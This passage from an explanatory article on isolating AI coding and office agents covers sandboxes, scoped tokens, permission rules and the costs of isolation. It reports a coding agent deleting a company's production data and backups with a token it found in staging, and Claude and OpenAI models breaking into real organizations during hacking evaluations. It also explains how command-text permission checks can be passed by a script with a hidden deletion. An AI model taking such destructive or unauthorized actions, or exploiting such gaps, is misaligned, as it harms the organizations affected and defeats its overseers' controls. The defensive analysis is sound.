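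### Where the separation failed

In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS was working in a staging environment, a copy of a service for trying out changes. It found an access token with broad permissions and used it to delete the company's production data and backups in a single call.

This case shows that a credential available in one environment can give an agent access to another. Staging and production may have been on different machines, but the agent could still reach production because a token with power over it was available in staging. With a narrower token, the call would have failed. If the backups had required a different account, the company could have restored its data from them. The agent did not rewrite its own host or harness, so the case is not evidence that self-modification is dangerous.

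In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure, in which Claude models broke into three real organizations during tests of their hacking abilities. The models had been told their machines were offline, but the machines had live internet access. This false description may have made things worse, since a model told it is offline could reasonably treat every system it can reach as part of the exercise.

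Also in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Isolation can also fail indirectly. Anthropic warns that programs outside a sandbox may act on files an agent wrote inside it.

The evaluations show why a boundary stated in a prompt differs from one that the system enforces. Telling a model "You have no internet access" does not disconnect it from the network. An instruction such as "do not touch production" influences what the model tries, but it fails if the model misreads it, forgets it in a long session or doesn't realize that a token belongs to production. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may even bypass such instructions to achieve their goals. A firewall that blocks the connection still works in all of these cases.

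Many products also have permission rules, which fall between the two. Before a command runs, Claude Code compares its text with a list of rules, and in one mode a separate model checks whether it is safe. These checks don't depend on the agent's cooperation, but they assess only what the command appears to do. Suppose the rules allow the office agent to run its test script, and the script contains a line that deletes old conversations. The command passes because the deletion isn't in its text. A sandbox restricts the running process, so the deletion fails if the conversations are outside the writable folder.

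*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies of the security of AI-assisted programming. It reports that most proposed defenses rely on a model's judgment and address one threat at a time, and it lists enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the open research problems. Some limits are hard to express except in a prompt. An operating system can stop an office agent from opening the payroll folder, but it cannot determine whether an email to a supplier reveals too much about a customer.

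### What isolation costs

Anthropic describes the processing overhead of its sandbox as minimal, though some file operations may be slightly slower. The larger delay is the time people spend approving new sites, reviewing changes and finding out why a command that works outside the sandbox fails inside it. But a sandbox can also remove many interruptions, because Claude Code and Codex can both run commands that stay within its limits without asking the user to approve each one. For long tasks, this may save more time than the restrictions take up.

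Missing tools are a harder problem, especially for an agent that works on its own platform. Docker, which builds images and runs containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests running it outside, but also warns that access to Docker's control channel amounts to access to the host. An agent that builds its own replacement would therefore need a tool that undoes its isolation. NVIDIA removes compilers from NemoClaw's image for similar reasons and advises building code in a separate container. In the small team's system, the build pipeline builds the images, so the agent can't tell whether its image builds until the pipeline has run.

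Such delays tempt people to make exceptions, and the exceptions tend to stay in place. When an operator approves a new site in NemoClaw, the approval lasts until somebody destroys and recreates the sandbox, so an agent that has run for a year may have access to many sites that nobody remembers approving. NemoClaw also has an optional setting for personal use that opens the standard web ports to nearly every address, which removes most of the network protection. In Claude Code, developers can add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, and administrators cannot lock that list.

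Isolation also makes tests less like production. The workspace has invented conversations, a simulated chat service and no real keys. Suppose the real chat service accepts only 30 messages a minute and the simulated one has no limit. The new router would pass every test, then lose replies in production when traffic exceeded that limit. The programmers could give the test containers a real chat account with a few test users, which would reveal the limit, but they would then have another credential to protect.

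The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend introducing agents in phases, with more access and autonomy as confidence grows. For a single office agent, image 42 could spend its first day drafting emails without permission to send them. The programmers would see how it handles real requests while its mistakes are still easy to correct, but employees would have to send the emails themselves that day. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would bar the office agent from customer records, which it needs for much of its useful work.
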